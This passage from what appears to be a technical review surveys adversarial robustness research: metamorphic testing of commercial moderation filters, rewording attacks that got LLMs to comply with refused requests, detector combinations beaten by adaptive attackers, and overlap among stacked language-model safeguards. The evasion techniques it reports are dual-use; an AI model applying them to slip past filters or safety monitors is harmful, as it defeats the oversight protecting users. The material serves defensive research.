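The two text studies broadly agree that protection carries over better to similar attacks than to different ones. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports the same for malware, with no reliable transfer between two very different kinds of attack. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but protection sometimes fails to carry over to similar attacks and sometimes does carry over to different ones.

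Training on one class of attack can give some protection against another. Training on small $\ell_2$ changes made Kang and colleagues' models more resistant to snow and warping, and training BERT on two other attacks nearly doubled the share of lookalike spam it caught. But training can also fail to protect against stronger attacks of the same class. In Stutz and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a model given ordinary adversarial training had an error rate of 1.7% when attacked at the limit used in training. Raising that limit by a third, with the same kind of attack, increased the error rate to 100%.

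It is also unclear what counts as a class. Salman and colleagues treat lookalike letters as different in kind from everything in the two-attack training. But that training included invisible characters, which also exploit the encoding of text, and the paper lists both attacks as "imperceptible". Anyone who used that grouping would have predicted good transfer. The rule can be tested only if researchers set the boundaries between classes before they see the results.

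A more useful definition would refer to the model instead of the attack. The tighter theorem in the previous section uses the distance that a new attack moves the model's features from those of the nearest attack in training. A lookalike letter seems almost identical to the original to a human reader, but it may turn a familiar word into an unknown one for a model that reads character codes. This would explain why BERT handled visible misspellings better than invisible substitutions, but it is only a hypothesis because none of these studies measured the distance between features.

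### What a list of withheld attacks can't show

The average depends on which attacks are included and how they are counted. The BERT model trained on two attacks averages 95% over the seven withheld attacks. Five of the seven are edits to letters or words, and counting those five as a single attack lowers the average to 91%. A sensible spammer would pick the attack that the model handles worst, against which it scores 80% however the average is calculated.

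A worst-case figure doesn't have this problem, but it is only an upper limit on how well the model would do against an attacker who can also use attacks not on the list. It also matters whether the attacks were adaptive. Stutz and colleagues redesigned their attacks to exploit the confidence threshold, but Salman and colleagues did not redesign theirs for each new filter.

Once a benchmark is public, developers can also train on its withheld attacks or choose settings that score well on them, which is why Kang and colleagues ask people not to train on the six attacks in their benchmark. Attackers choose their methods deliberately, so the listed attacks are not a random sample of future attacks, and stopping nine out of ten of them doesn't mean a filter has a 90% chance of stopping the next one.

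## What metamorphic testing finds and whether retraining on it helps

Test attacks are more useful if they resemble what attackers really do. One way to build them is to collect messages that people have disguised to get past a filter, work out what they changed, and turn each change into a metamorphic relation. The relation is that if the filter blocks a message, it should also block the disguised version. Researchers have tested commercial filters for text, images and audio this way, then retrained models on the failures.

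### Commercial moderation filters

For *MTTM*, the study of text moderation with eleven relations, three annotators read 2,000 messages and identified 121 that someone had disguised. More than a third of these used words that sound like the original, such as "dye" for "die". The researchers then disguised other harmful messages in the same ways and sent them to filters from Google, Baidu and Huawei and to two research models.

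The tests started only from messages the filter already blocked, so the error rate is the share of disguised versions that got through. The table gives the rates for six of the relations. Google's filter has no category for spam, so its column covers abusive messages. The rates can't be used to rank the filters, because the filters were tested on different sets of messages.

| Change to the message | Google (abuse) | Baidu (spam) | Huawei (spam) | Research model (spam) |
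|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | 83.9% | 52.2% | 82.5% | 83.6% |
| Words that sound alike | 73.4% | 48.9% | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| Lookalike characters | 19.4% | 51.0% | 75.7% | 84.0% |
| Spaces inside words | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.0% |
| Added symbols | 57.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 28.8% |
| Harmless text around the message | 41.7% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Padding worked well against early spam filters but got almost no spam past these. Putting spaces inside words got nothing past Baidu's and Huawei's filters but fooled the research model 87% of the time. *MTTM* suggests that the commercial products clean up the text with fixed rules before they classify it. If so, a simple rule can beat a trained model on the trick the rule was written for, although it doesn't help with abbreviations.

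The error rates exclude spam that the filter missed before it was disguised. Baidu's filter caught only 280 of 1,000 undisguised spam messages. Abbreviations would cut that to about 134, but the 720 it missed without any disguise are a bigger problem.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, did the same for text inside pictures, the method used in image spam. They found 240 deliberately altered images among 5,000 from social media and derived 21 relations from them. Their testing tool, OASIS, applied these relations to products from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The five products detected an average of 97.8% of 150 harmful images from the internet, but each had a 100% error rate on at least one relation.

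Some of the worst results come from changes that few people make. Scribbling over the picture appeared in 46% of the altered images, and Google's filter missed only 6% of abuse disguised that way. It missed all of the mirrored text, but mirroring appeared in 7.5% of the altered images. Google's average error rate on abuse is 56% if every relation counts equally, and 35% if each relation is weighted by how often people used it.

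The lower figure is a better guide to ordinary traffic, but an attacker who discovers that mirrored text gets through can send only that. Losing readers might stop a spammer, since most people won't flip an advert to read it, but two people exchanging forbidden material may not mind the extra effort.

In *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) derived 14 relations from 2,000 recordings and tested five audio products. Average error rates ranged from 16.7% for Nextdata to 51.1% for Tencent. Ring modulation, which makes a voice sound metallic, got between 44% and 100% of clips past each product. Evening out the loud and quiet parts got at most 9.3% past any of them.

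In all three studies, people rated how harmful a sample of the altered content still was. The ratings averaged between 4.5 and 4.9 out of 5, so most of these failures are probably real.

### When a broken relation is not a fault

Some metamorphic relations produce *false positives*, where the relation is broken but the system has done nothing wrong, and others don't. The identity sin(π − x) = sin x is exact, so it produces no false positives apart from those caused by rounding. Relations between sentences are less exact. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that an alteration can accidentally shift the meaning, and that two different outputs can both be acceptable.

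The largest study of language models is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025). They collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them in a tool called LLMorph, and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The models had to answer questions about a passage, decide whether one statement followed from another, judge sentiment and name the relationship between two people or things. On average, the models' outputs broke the relation in 18% of tests. The rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%, and GPT-4 had the lowest overall rate, at 14%.

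The researchers then checked more than 900 of the broken relations by hand. About 62% were real faults and 38% were false positives, most commonly caused by alterations that changed the text too much or too little. In one test, "What is the capital of Chile?" became "What is the apitpul of Chile?", and a different answer to the second question isn't obviously a fault.

The other main cause was how the tool compared answers. It converted free-form answers into vectors and treated two answers as equivalent if their similarity was above 0.8. Asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model might reply "son" once and "successor" the next time. Both are reasonable, but the tool may count them as a contradiction.

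Rerunning failed tests doesn't separate real faults from false positives. Cho and colleagues reran every failed test nine times, and only 28% failed in all ten runs. Among the tests checked by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false positives failed every time, so discarding unstable failures would remove both at about the same rate.

False positives can be far more common than 38%. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tested safety claims from the system cards, documents developers publish about a model's behaviour, for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Of the 56 claims they found, 29 could be tested with prompts, and only 17 of those had a relevant prompt in SORRY-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests.

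They took 97 harmful requests, produced 1,836 altered versions and ran them on both models. The metamorphic relation was that a model that refuses the original request should also refuse the altered one. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases where a refusal seemed to turn into compliance. Human reviewers confirmed that in 19 of these (6.1%), the altered request kept its harmful intent and the model complied.

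When each altered request ran once on each model, the apparent failure rate was 8.5% and the confirmed rate was 0.5%. Most flags are false alarms when real failures are rare, so we should expect the share of false alarms to grow as models become more reliable.

The 19 confirmed failures still matter because they contradict six of the nine claims that had relevant prompts and that refusals could test, although both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list racial slurs, then listed some in response to a reworded request about a different group. It did so in all four repeats.

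The expected result also has to fit the claim being tested. For example, one documented claim is that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so a model that stops refusing in such a test is behaving as documented.

Testers can also misinterpret their own metamorphic relations. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* applied four changes to about 200 short reviews. The model kept its label for all the reviews after a synonym replacement, 98.5% after a misspelling and 96.5% after a change of word order. When the program inserted "not", which should reverse the label, only 28.5% of labels changed.

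The model may well handle negation badly, but 28.5% is not a reliable measure of how badly. Two of the listed violations went from negative to positive, as the relation requires. One of those two sentences begins "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable", which isn't clearly positive or negative.

One way to reduce false positives is to check the altered inputs before using them. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) assessed 50 ways of altering images as tests for image search. If someone searches with a picture of a dog in simulated fog, the system should still return dogs. But a wrong result doesn't reveal a fault in the system if the fog hides the dog completely, and the test is too easy if the fog is barely visible.

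They therefore had a vision-language model score how realistic the altered images looked. Simulated weather and a technique called SaSPA gave the best balance between causing failures and looking realistic. Generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, produced some of the least realistic images. They tested each technique at only one strength, so the ranking might change at others.

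### Faults that metamorphic tests miss

A system can also satisfy a relation by being wrong in the same way twice. Cho and colleagues used datasets with known answers, so they could compare the metamorphic result with whether the model's original answer was correct. The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.

| | Relation held | Relation broke |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 53% | 11% |
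| Original answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, but only 10% of tests had both a wrong original answer and a broken metamorphic relation. Metamorphic testing therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been acceptable, especially in the task about relationships, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

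The 11% in the top right is the most relevant result for research on attacks. In these cases the model got the original input right but apparently got the altered version wrong, which is what an attacker wants. An ordinary test on the original inputs would have missed these failures, though some of them are false positives.

Metamorphic tests also usually apply a change once instead of searching for its most damaging version. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on an English audio model. Their metamorphic tests succeeded 57.2% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a ten-step gradient search with full access to the model. Two searches that used only the model's outputs did worse than the metamorphic tests, at 35.0% and 10.5%, but the researchers limited both to a few steps.

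A filter that passes metamorphic tests may therefore still be vulnerable to someone who can search thoroughly for inputs it misses. But the tests are quick. In *MTTM*, each test needed one query, and two search-based attacks took about 73 and 605 times as long to run.

### What retraining achieves

All three moderation studies then retrained a model on altered content. Each used one openly available system, because companies don't give outsiders access to the models behind their commercial products. The ranges in the table run from the easiest relation to the hardest.

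| Study | System retrained | Altered examples used | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MTTM* (text) | BERT | 300 | 12–81% | 0–5.9% |
| Wang, Huang and colleagues (images) | A text reader and BERT | 1,000 | 44–100% | 4–36% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues (audio) | Roblox's voice classifier | A fifth of the generated clips | 20–100% | 0–40% |

These are large improvements from few examples. In the audio study, the retrained model's error rate, averaged over the relations, was about 7% for both insults and pornography, which is higher than the "nearly 0%" reported in the study's summary. The model still missed 40% of insults with boosted bass. In the image study, the worst remaining error rate was 36%, for mirrored text.

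The main weakness is that every study retested its model on the same relations that had supplied the training examples. The results therefore show that a developer can teach a model to handle changes the developer knows about, but not how the model would handle new ones.

The text result might show even less than that. *MTTM* disguises only the 20 words most typical of each dataset, and several of its relations always replace a given word in the same way. A model could do well in the retest by memorising the disguised forms of those 20 words, without learning to recognise lookalike characters in general. Retesting with different words would show whether this had happened.

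The model may also have learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of abuse, because all 300 of the added text examples were abusive. Its accuracy on the original test set fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%, but that would not reveal the problem unless the set contained many harmless messages with strange spelling. The added examples in the image study were also all labelled toxic. A spam filter retrained in this way might start blocking harmless messages that contain typing errors.

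The audio study did include altered harmless clips, and the average share that the model wrongly flagged rose from 1.4% to 3.3%. This increase could partly be chance, because there were only about 20 harmless clips for most of the changes. It is still a good reason to add altered harmless examples to the training data and the tests.

### Withholding relations

None of the three moderation studies trained a model on some relations and tested it on others. *MTTM*, which has eleven relations, could have trained eleven versions of the model, leaving a different relation out of each, and tested each version on the omitted relation.

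Even that could be too easy, because relations overlap. *MTTM* notes that some disguises fit two of its categories, since characters that look alike can also sound alike. A harder test would withhold a whole group of relations, such as all changes to characters, and train only on changes to words and sentences.

The closest evidence on whether retraining helps against unfamiliar changes is an experiment on text-message spam by Salman and colleagues, in which every attack was a change that should have left the verdict the same. Against lookalike letters, training on two other changes gave about two-thirds of the improvement that training on all nine did. Retesting only on the changes used in training would therefore overstate the protection against new ones. Retraining on metamorphic relations probably does help against some unfamiliar changes, but by less than the moderation studies might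 suggest.

Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations written for the specific system, rerunning them whenever the model or its prompt changes, and watching for a rise in the failure rate. Keeping a few of these relations out of the training data permanently would make sense, so that at least part of the test measures more than what the model was trained on.

Language models could help supply new relations. Zheng and colleagues, who reviewed 93 studies, describe systems that derive relations from documentation or source code and write the programs that apply them. This could reduce dependence on tricks the developer has already noticed, but people would still have to check that the relations are sound.

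Retraining isn't always the right repair, either. In ordinary software, a failed test usually leads an engineer to a particular piece of code, but Terragni points out that a failure in a language model doesn't. The fix might be a better prompt, an output filter or further training, and the test doesn't show which.

### Neuron coverage

*Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's artificial neurons that the tests activate, by analogy with the share of an ordinary program's code that they run. Each neuron $n$ produces a number $a_n(x)$ for an input $x$, and a tester counts the neuron as covered if that number exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input in the test set $T$:

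$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{\text{number of neurons with } \max_{x \in T} a_n(x) > t}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

If 850 of a spam filter's 1,000 neurons pass the threshold at some point during testing, coverage is 85%. A tester can then look for inputs that activate the other 150.

The comparison with ordinary code is weak, because a neuron is rarely right or wrong on its own. Its effect depends on the other neurons. Two neurons may each be active in some test but never in the same one, and a network of 1,000 neurons has $2^{1000}$ patterns of active and inactive neurons. An attack can use a new combination of neurons that the tests have covered only one by one, so there is little reason to expect full neuron coverage to make a model robust.

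*Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* identifies another limitation of coverage, which can make tests more varied but doesn't define the correct behaviour. A tester could use coverage to choose the inputs and metamorphic relations to judge the outputs. The paper also mentions *surprise adequacy*, which measures how different a test input is from the training data. This seems more relevant to unforeseen attacks, where the aim is to find inputs unlike those the model learned from.

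The moderation studies don't report neuron coverage before and after retraining, so their results can't show whether higher coverage goes with fewer errors. Outside testers couldn't have measured coverage in the commercial filters, because they see only the filters' verdicts.

### Using the relations to detect attacks

Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues turned metamorphic relations into a runtime consistency check in *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019). They used rotation, shear (slanting the image), scaling and shifting, which are all *affine transformations*, meaning they keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. A photograph of a ship still shows a ship after any of these, so the classifier's confidence should hardly change.

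Their classifier sorted photographs into 15 mostly military and maritime classes, such as submarines and container ships. The detector works as follows:

1. Record the classifier's answer and its confidence $v_0$ in that answer.
2. Apply 60 versions of one transformation, such as 60 slightly different rotations, and record the confidence $v_k$ in the same answer each time.
3. Flag the image if, for any $k$, $|v_0 - v_k| > m_k + 1.5\,s_k$.

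Here $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the change in confidence for clean images. In one example, rotating an attacked image by half a degree cut the classifier's confidence that it showed a submarine from about 73% to 13%. Across 1,000 pairs of images, the same rotation changed confidence by an average of 0.5 percentage points for clean images and 33 points for attacked ones.

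On new images, the detector caught 79.3% of attacks when it tested with rotation, 85.3% with scaling, 90% with shear and 93.7% with shifting. It wrongly flagged 3% of clean images with rotation and none with the other three. The zeros are surprising because the limit in step 3 for a shear of one degree is 5.6 points, and at least one of the clean images measured earlier had changed by 27.4 points. A rule that flags an image for failing any of 60 such tests would normally be expected to flag a few clean ones.

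The check still worked even though the classifier had been trained on randomly transformed images, a mild form of invariance training. That fits Bahat and colleagues' result for flipped images. But the experiment didn't include a classifier trained without the transformations for comparison, so the training could still have made attacks somewhat harder to detect.

All the attacks came from a single-step gradient method that used full knowledge of the classifier but took no account of the detector, so the detector was not tested against an adaptive attacker. The attacks were also too small for a person to notice, so the results don't cover perceptible ones. Mekala and colleagues planned to try stronger methods, and they cite a similar detector that caught 70% of attacks made with one of those stronger methods on smaller images.

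An adaptive attacker would look for a change that fools the classifier and keeps its confidence steady when the image moves. Mekala and colleagues' introduction describes an existing attack of this kind, a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle from any camera angle. A detector that relies on small rotations might well miss the turtle, because it still fools the classifier when the viewpoint changes by much more than half a degree.

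## Experiments on complete combinations, against fixed and adaptive attackers

A developer who worries about attacks like the turtle can add other defences in the hope of catching what the detector misses. To find out whether this works, experimenters have to build the whole system and attack it. They should also repeat the test with each part removed in turn (an *ablation*), to see whether a good result comes entirely from one part. They should try an attacker who knows about every part as well, but few experiments do all of this.

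### Training and runtime defences together

Wen, Danso and Danso (2025), in *Improving Security-Sensitive Deep Learning Models through Adversarial Training and Hybrid Defense Mechanisms*, built one of the fuller combinations. Their image classifier goes through adversarial training in stages, starting with small changes and moving on to larger ones. At runtime, an anomaly detector compares the classifier's raw scores $z(x)$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its scores on clean images:

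$$\text{anomaly score} = \frac{|z(x)-\mu|}{\sigma}$$

If the score passes a threshold, the system tries to clean the image, either by rebuilding it with another network or by adding random noise. Several models then vote on the answer, and the more reliable ones get more weight. A false alarm probably does less harm here than in a system that rejects flagged inputs, because the system still gives an answer.

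On CIFAR-10, the system correctly classified 85.1% of clean images and 66.5% of attacked ones, compared with 83.0% and 65.4% for ordinary adversarial training. The staged training and the three runtime defences together therefore added only 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on attacked images. The lead was larger on a set of German traffic signs, where the system scored 57.8% and ordinary adversarial training scored 52.9% against a multi-step gradient search. Wen and colleagues also report a 40% reduction in training costs.

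They didn't remove parts one at a time, so the gains could come from the staged training, the runtime defences or both. They used four standard attacks, including AutoAttack, which they call adaptive. AutoAttack adjusts its step sizes as it searches, but it doesn't take account of the anomaly detector, the cleaning step or the vote, and they describe no attack built to get past all three. The attacks may also have been fairly weak. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate under a 20-step search, so 65.4% is surprisingly high for ordinary adversarial training.

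*Trans-defense* (2025) trains one network to strip attacks out of images, then retrains the classifier on the cleaned images. It also tested the system without the retraining. Under a multi-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 74.8% without retraining and 83.3% with it. Across four standard attacks, retraining raised accuracy by 8 to 15 points. But 83% is well above the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues' best model reached under AutoAttack after an enormous amount of training, probably because these attacks were easier rather than because the defence was so much better.

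Adding a defence can also make a system worse at its main job. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) protects a detector that looks for defects in photographs of manufactured goods. One defence cleans up the features the detector extracts, and another averages its results over slightly shifted copies of the photograph. With the first defence alone, the attacked detector ranked a random defective item above a random sound one 78.4% of the time. Adding the second lowered this by 2.2 percentage points on the same dataset but made the system much better at locating defects. The first defence alone would therefore be better for a factory that only needed to know whether an item was defective.

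### Adding defences in turn

In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) compared several defences for a detector of attacks on an industrial control system. They started by averaging the scores of three neural networks, then added other techniques in turn.

| Defence | Share of attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Three networks, scores averaged | 33% |
| + thresholds that follow recent conditions | 37% |
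| + input cleaning | 39% |
| + adversarial training, static attacker | 49% |
| + adversarial training, adaptive attacker | 45% |
| Detector trained by reinforcement learning, alone | 41% |
| That detector with the three networks and adversarial training | 52% |

Adversarial training added the most, 6 or 10 points, compared with 4 for the thresholds and 2 for input cleaning. However, these gains could depend on the order in which the parts were added. Input cleaning might have added more if it had come first, or nothing if it had come after adversarial training. Removing each part from the finished system would better show whether the system still needs it.

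It is also unclear whether "static" and "adaptive" describe the attacker used in training or the one used in the test. If they describe the test, the detector scored 4 points lower against an attacker who adapted. If they describe the training, the detector trained against the stronger attacker performed worse, which would be more surprising.

Pasikhani and colleagues say the best combination kept false alarms under control, but they give no false positive rates for this comparison. Those rates matter because a detector can always catch more attacks by flagging more inputs, including harmless ones. Even the best combination missed 48% of attacks.

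### Comparing two defences without joining them

The physics study *Shapes are not enough* tested adversarial training and a separate detector on the same attacks, but never together. Its networks classify simulated particle collisions by whether they contain a Higgs boson. Attacks changed the undefended networks' answers about 70% of the time. Adversarial training cut this to about 20% on average, or 15% if the experimenters picked the best round of retraining each time. With the detector, the figure was 5% to 8%.

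The detector therefore missed 7% to 11% of the attacks that fooled the undefended networks. If it missed the same share of the attacks that still fool an adversarially trained network, using both defences would cut the attack success rate to about 2%. If both defences fail on the same attacks, the rate could stay at 5% to 8%, and the adversarial training would have added nothing. The study could have tested which estimate is closer to the truth.

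The attackers knew the networks' design and training data but not their exact parameters, and they weren't targeting the detector. The experimenters had started with attackers who knew everything about the classifier, but found it very hard to build networks that could withstand them.

The detector also raised false alarms, flagging about a fifth of clean events at strict settings in a second physics task. Some of these errors were systematic, because certain clean events set off the detector in several of ten independent training runs, more often than chance would predict. A spam filter with a similar problem would repeatedly block mail from the same few legitimate senders.

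### Many weak defences

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, argue that a large and varied collection of weak defences can be strong. Each weak defence is a classifier trained on images altered in one way, such as rotated, shifted or compressed. When an image arrives, the system alters it in all these ways, passes each version to the matching classifier, and combines the answers by voting or averaging. This resembles data augmentation followed by SmoothLLM's vote, except that each alteration has its own model. Meng and colleagues used 72 weak defences for handwritten digits and 22 for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

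In the easiest tests, the attacker targeted the undefended model and didn't know about ATHENA. ATHENA beat adversarial training in most of these tests. Under one attack on CIFAR-100, it misclassified 34.6% of images, compared with 50.4% for an adversarially trained model. A weak defence picked at random misclassified 52.3%, so the advantage came from combining the defences. None of ATHENA's classifiers had been trained on attacks, so this is some evidence that variety helps against attacks nobody trained for.

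Meng and colleagues varied the number of defences rather than removing particular ones. They built random collections of 2 to 14 weak defences, five of each size, and looked at the worst-performing collection of each size. Under one attack, its error rate fell from 50% to 26% as the collections grew. Variety also mattered on CIFAR-100, where mixed collections generally made far fewer errors than collections that used only rotations or only shifts.

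They then tested an attacker who knew the whole system, using a limit on how far each image could move from the original.

| Limit on the change | Attacks that fooled the vote | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4% | Under 2 seconds |
| 0.275 | 71.8% | 34 seconds |

The change is measured as a fraction of the original image's overall size, and a change of 0.275 heavily distorts the image. The stronger attack on ATHENA took 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended model, which took about a fifth of a second.

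ATHENA was harder to fool for an attacker who could only send images and see the resulting labels. With 5,000 queries per image, this attacker needed changes about 16 times as large to fool a 12-part version of ATHENA as to fool the undefended model. This is encouraging for an online service that hides its model and limits queries.

Meng and colleagues also put an anomaly detector in front of the digit classifiers. It caught 89.8% of the strongest full-knowledge attacks, and the combined system either caught or correctly classified more than 90% of attacks at every strength. But the attacker had designed those images to fool the vote, not the detector, so the combination was still tested only against a fixed attacker.

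### Attackers who know the whole combination

Three years earlier, He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, had asked whether several weak defences could make a strong one, and tested three combinations against an attacker who knew every part:

- *Feature squeezing*, the runtime check that compares predictions before and after simplifying an image, combines two simplifications here: reducing the colours and smoothing.
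- A *specialist ensemble* combines a general classifier with others that each handle a subset of the classes. An image on which they disagree is suspect.
- The last combination joins three separately designed anomaly detectors, any of which can veto an image.

The contrast between fixed and adaptive tests is clearest for feature squeezing. Its developers had reported 99.7% accuracy on an even mix of clean images and fixed attacks. Later, He and colleagues searched for images that fool the classifier and keep its predictions stable. They succeeded with every image they tried, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The two other combinations also failed every time.

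The attacks did have to change the images more than before. The table gives the average straight-line distance between the original and attacked images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Combination | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialist ensemble, digits | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
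| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

On digits, fooling the full feature-squeezing system required a change 23% larger than fooling the better of its two components alone. The specialist ensemble raised the required change by 81% over an undefended classifier, and the three detectors together raised it by about 60%. He et al. considered all of these changes small, and on CIFAR-10 a person still couldn't see them.

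The drop from 0.95 to 0.60 looks odd, because adding a check shouldn't make an attack easier. Let $d_i(x)$ be the smallest change to $x$ that fools the classifier and gets past check $i$. If any check can veto the image, the smallest change that gets past all of them satisfies

$$d_{\text{all}}(x) \ge \max_i d_i(x)$$

However, the change an attack search finds may not be the smallest one that works. The two searches also had slightly different goals, since one had to keep the image misclassified after simplification and the other had to keep the predictions close together. The 0.95 therefore probably overestimates what the weaker system required.

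The inequality sets no upper limit on the benefit of a combination. Two weak checks could be very hard to beat together if, for example, getting past one required a brighter image and getting past the other required a darker one. He and colleagues found little sign of such conflicts. When they tried images made to beat one of the three detectors on the other two, the images got through between 18% and 96% of the time. Images made to beat the first detector also beat the third 96% of the time, but images made to beat the third beat the first only 21% of the time.

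Each part in these experiments was already weak on its own against an attacker who knew about it. Two of the three detectors had been trained on attacks, but the classifiers behind them had not been adversarially trained. The results are therefore strong evidence against stacking weak detectors, but weaker evidence against putting a detector in front of an adversarially trained model.

### How hard the attacker tries

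In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors one at a time and got past all of them. Six were much less effective than their developers believed even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. When the attacker knew everything, five of the ten gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

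The best of the ten was another consistency check, which runs the classifier about 30 times with random parts of the network switched off and flags the image if the answers vary. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though the changes were still invisible. In Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to beat it, the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. They worked out that their search used a poor measure of progress, changed the measure, and succeeded 98% of the time.

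If the researchers had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported that the defence withstood an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks therefore vary widely in effort, and a defence that survives one may not survive the next. This is a particular problem for combined defences, because each added part gives the attacker's search another way to fail, and a failed search looks the same as a robust defence.

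The detector that Meng and colleagues later added to ATHENA used code from the developers of this check, who had also supplied one of the three detectors in He and colleagues' veto system. There was therefore good reason to expect that an attacker who took the ATHENA detector into account would evade it more often than the 89.8% detection rate suggests.

Later retests followed the same pattern. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers defeated seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference, then all thirteen in a selection published between 2018 and 2020. The paper counts adversarial training as an exception that still holds up but doesn't carry over to other threat models. For language models, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 retest in which attacks on twelve published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time.

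Some recent studies do attack the whole system. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) tests its entire two-part defence against the attacker. It uses AutoAttack on the adversarially trained models it compares against, because they were trained on the simpler gradient search and would score too well on it. This is a sensible way to compare different designs, since each faces an attack suited to it.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far train their verifier on attacks aimed at the verifier itself. They tested the system with full-knowledge attacks and also ran an ablation. In the ablation, this training accounted for most of the gain in detection. Another part, which uses patterns of activity inside the network to guide the training attacks, mainly improved accuracy on clean images. Under full-knowledge attacks of the familiar kind on CIFAR-10, lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% reduced the share of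 attacks detected from about 39% to 22%. The system still did much better than the directly attacked detectors they compared it with.

### What the extra cost is worth

*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that independent detection signals are worth adding because an attacker has to evade all of them at once. The inequality above gives this limited support, and every combination that He and colleagues tested required larger changes than an undefended model. The disagreement is about how much larger the changes must be and whether the increase matters to the attacker.

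A limit on distortion is a real obstacle for an attack that has to stay hidden. ATHENA stopped more than 90% of attacks at the smaller limit, even when the attacker knew the whole system. The 71.8% figure is more relevant to a spammer whose pitch is in a picture, who may not mind if the picture looks strange. None of these studies tested attacks designed to be visible, such as stickers or reworded messages.

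The extra time per attack is a more general obstacle, but its importance depends on the number of attacks. At 34 seconds each, 10,000 different images would take nearly four days on one machine, compared with about half an hour against the undefended model. That delay could make a spam campaign with thin profits unprofitable. An attacker who needs only one image, or can send the same one to everybody, is delayed by only about half a minute.

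A fixed test can't measure either of these added difficulties for an attacker, because its attacks don't try to overcome them. The 99.7% figure for feature squeezing was probably accurate for the attacks its developers used, but it didn't show that a modest further change would defeat the system on every image. Tramèr's check of published detector claims is another reason for caution. Fixed tests are still useful for rejecting bad designs, and they may represent traffic from careless attackers reasonably well.

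Combinations also have drawbacks for the defender. ATHENA needs roughly one model's worth of memory for each of its weak defences, and extra layers can block more harmless inputs, as they did in the text-message ensembles and the stack of seven language-model safeguards. To compare two combinations fairly, experimenters should set them to the same false positive rate before counting the attacks each one stops.

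### Combining all four techniques

None of these experiments combines all four of adversarial training, data augmentation, metamorphic testing and anomaly detection. Wen and colleagues come fairly close by combining adversarial training with an anomaly detector, but they don't test metamorphic relations or retrain on the failures. Feature squeezing applies metamorphic relations at runtime to an ordinarily trained classifier. ATHENA uses something like augmentation and, in one version, a detector, but no adversarial training.

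A full test would need 16 versions of the same model, one for every way of including or leaving out each technique. Experimenters would have to design a new attack for each version, because an attack that works on a plain classifier may fail against a detector for reasons unrelated to robustness. They would also need attacks that the training left out, including some that a person would notice. For the spam filter, this could mean training on padding and misspellings, then letting an attacker who knows the whole filter try pictures and rewording as well.

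## Whether detectors in a layered defence miss the same attacks

A second layer helps most when it catches attacks that the first one misses. The formula for two layers requires a measured correlation, but developers who stack safeguards around language models have mostly assumed that different designs miss different attacks. Two studies from 2026 checked this assumption. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against an attacker who knew how each one worked. Karne, in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured overlap without an attacker.

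### Three ways to measure overlap

Suppose a spammer has 100 scams to advertise and faces two filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people often confuse:

- *Shared requests.* The spammer attacks each filter separately and can write a different message each time. A scam counts if some version gets past one filter and some version gets past the other.
- *Shared inputs.* Both filters receive the same message, which counts if it gets past both.
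- *Success against the assembled stack.* The spammer attacks the two filters running together.

Counting shared requests can give a very different result from counting shared inputs. Padding might get a lottery scam past one spam filter, while misspelling gets it past another. If each filter catches the trick that fools the other, the scam counts as a shared request, but neither message gets past both filters. The spammer might still get past both with a picture. The formula for two layers applies only to shared inputs. An earlier draft of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper measured shared requests but described the result as safeguards failing on the same inputs.

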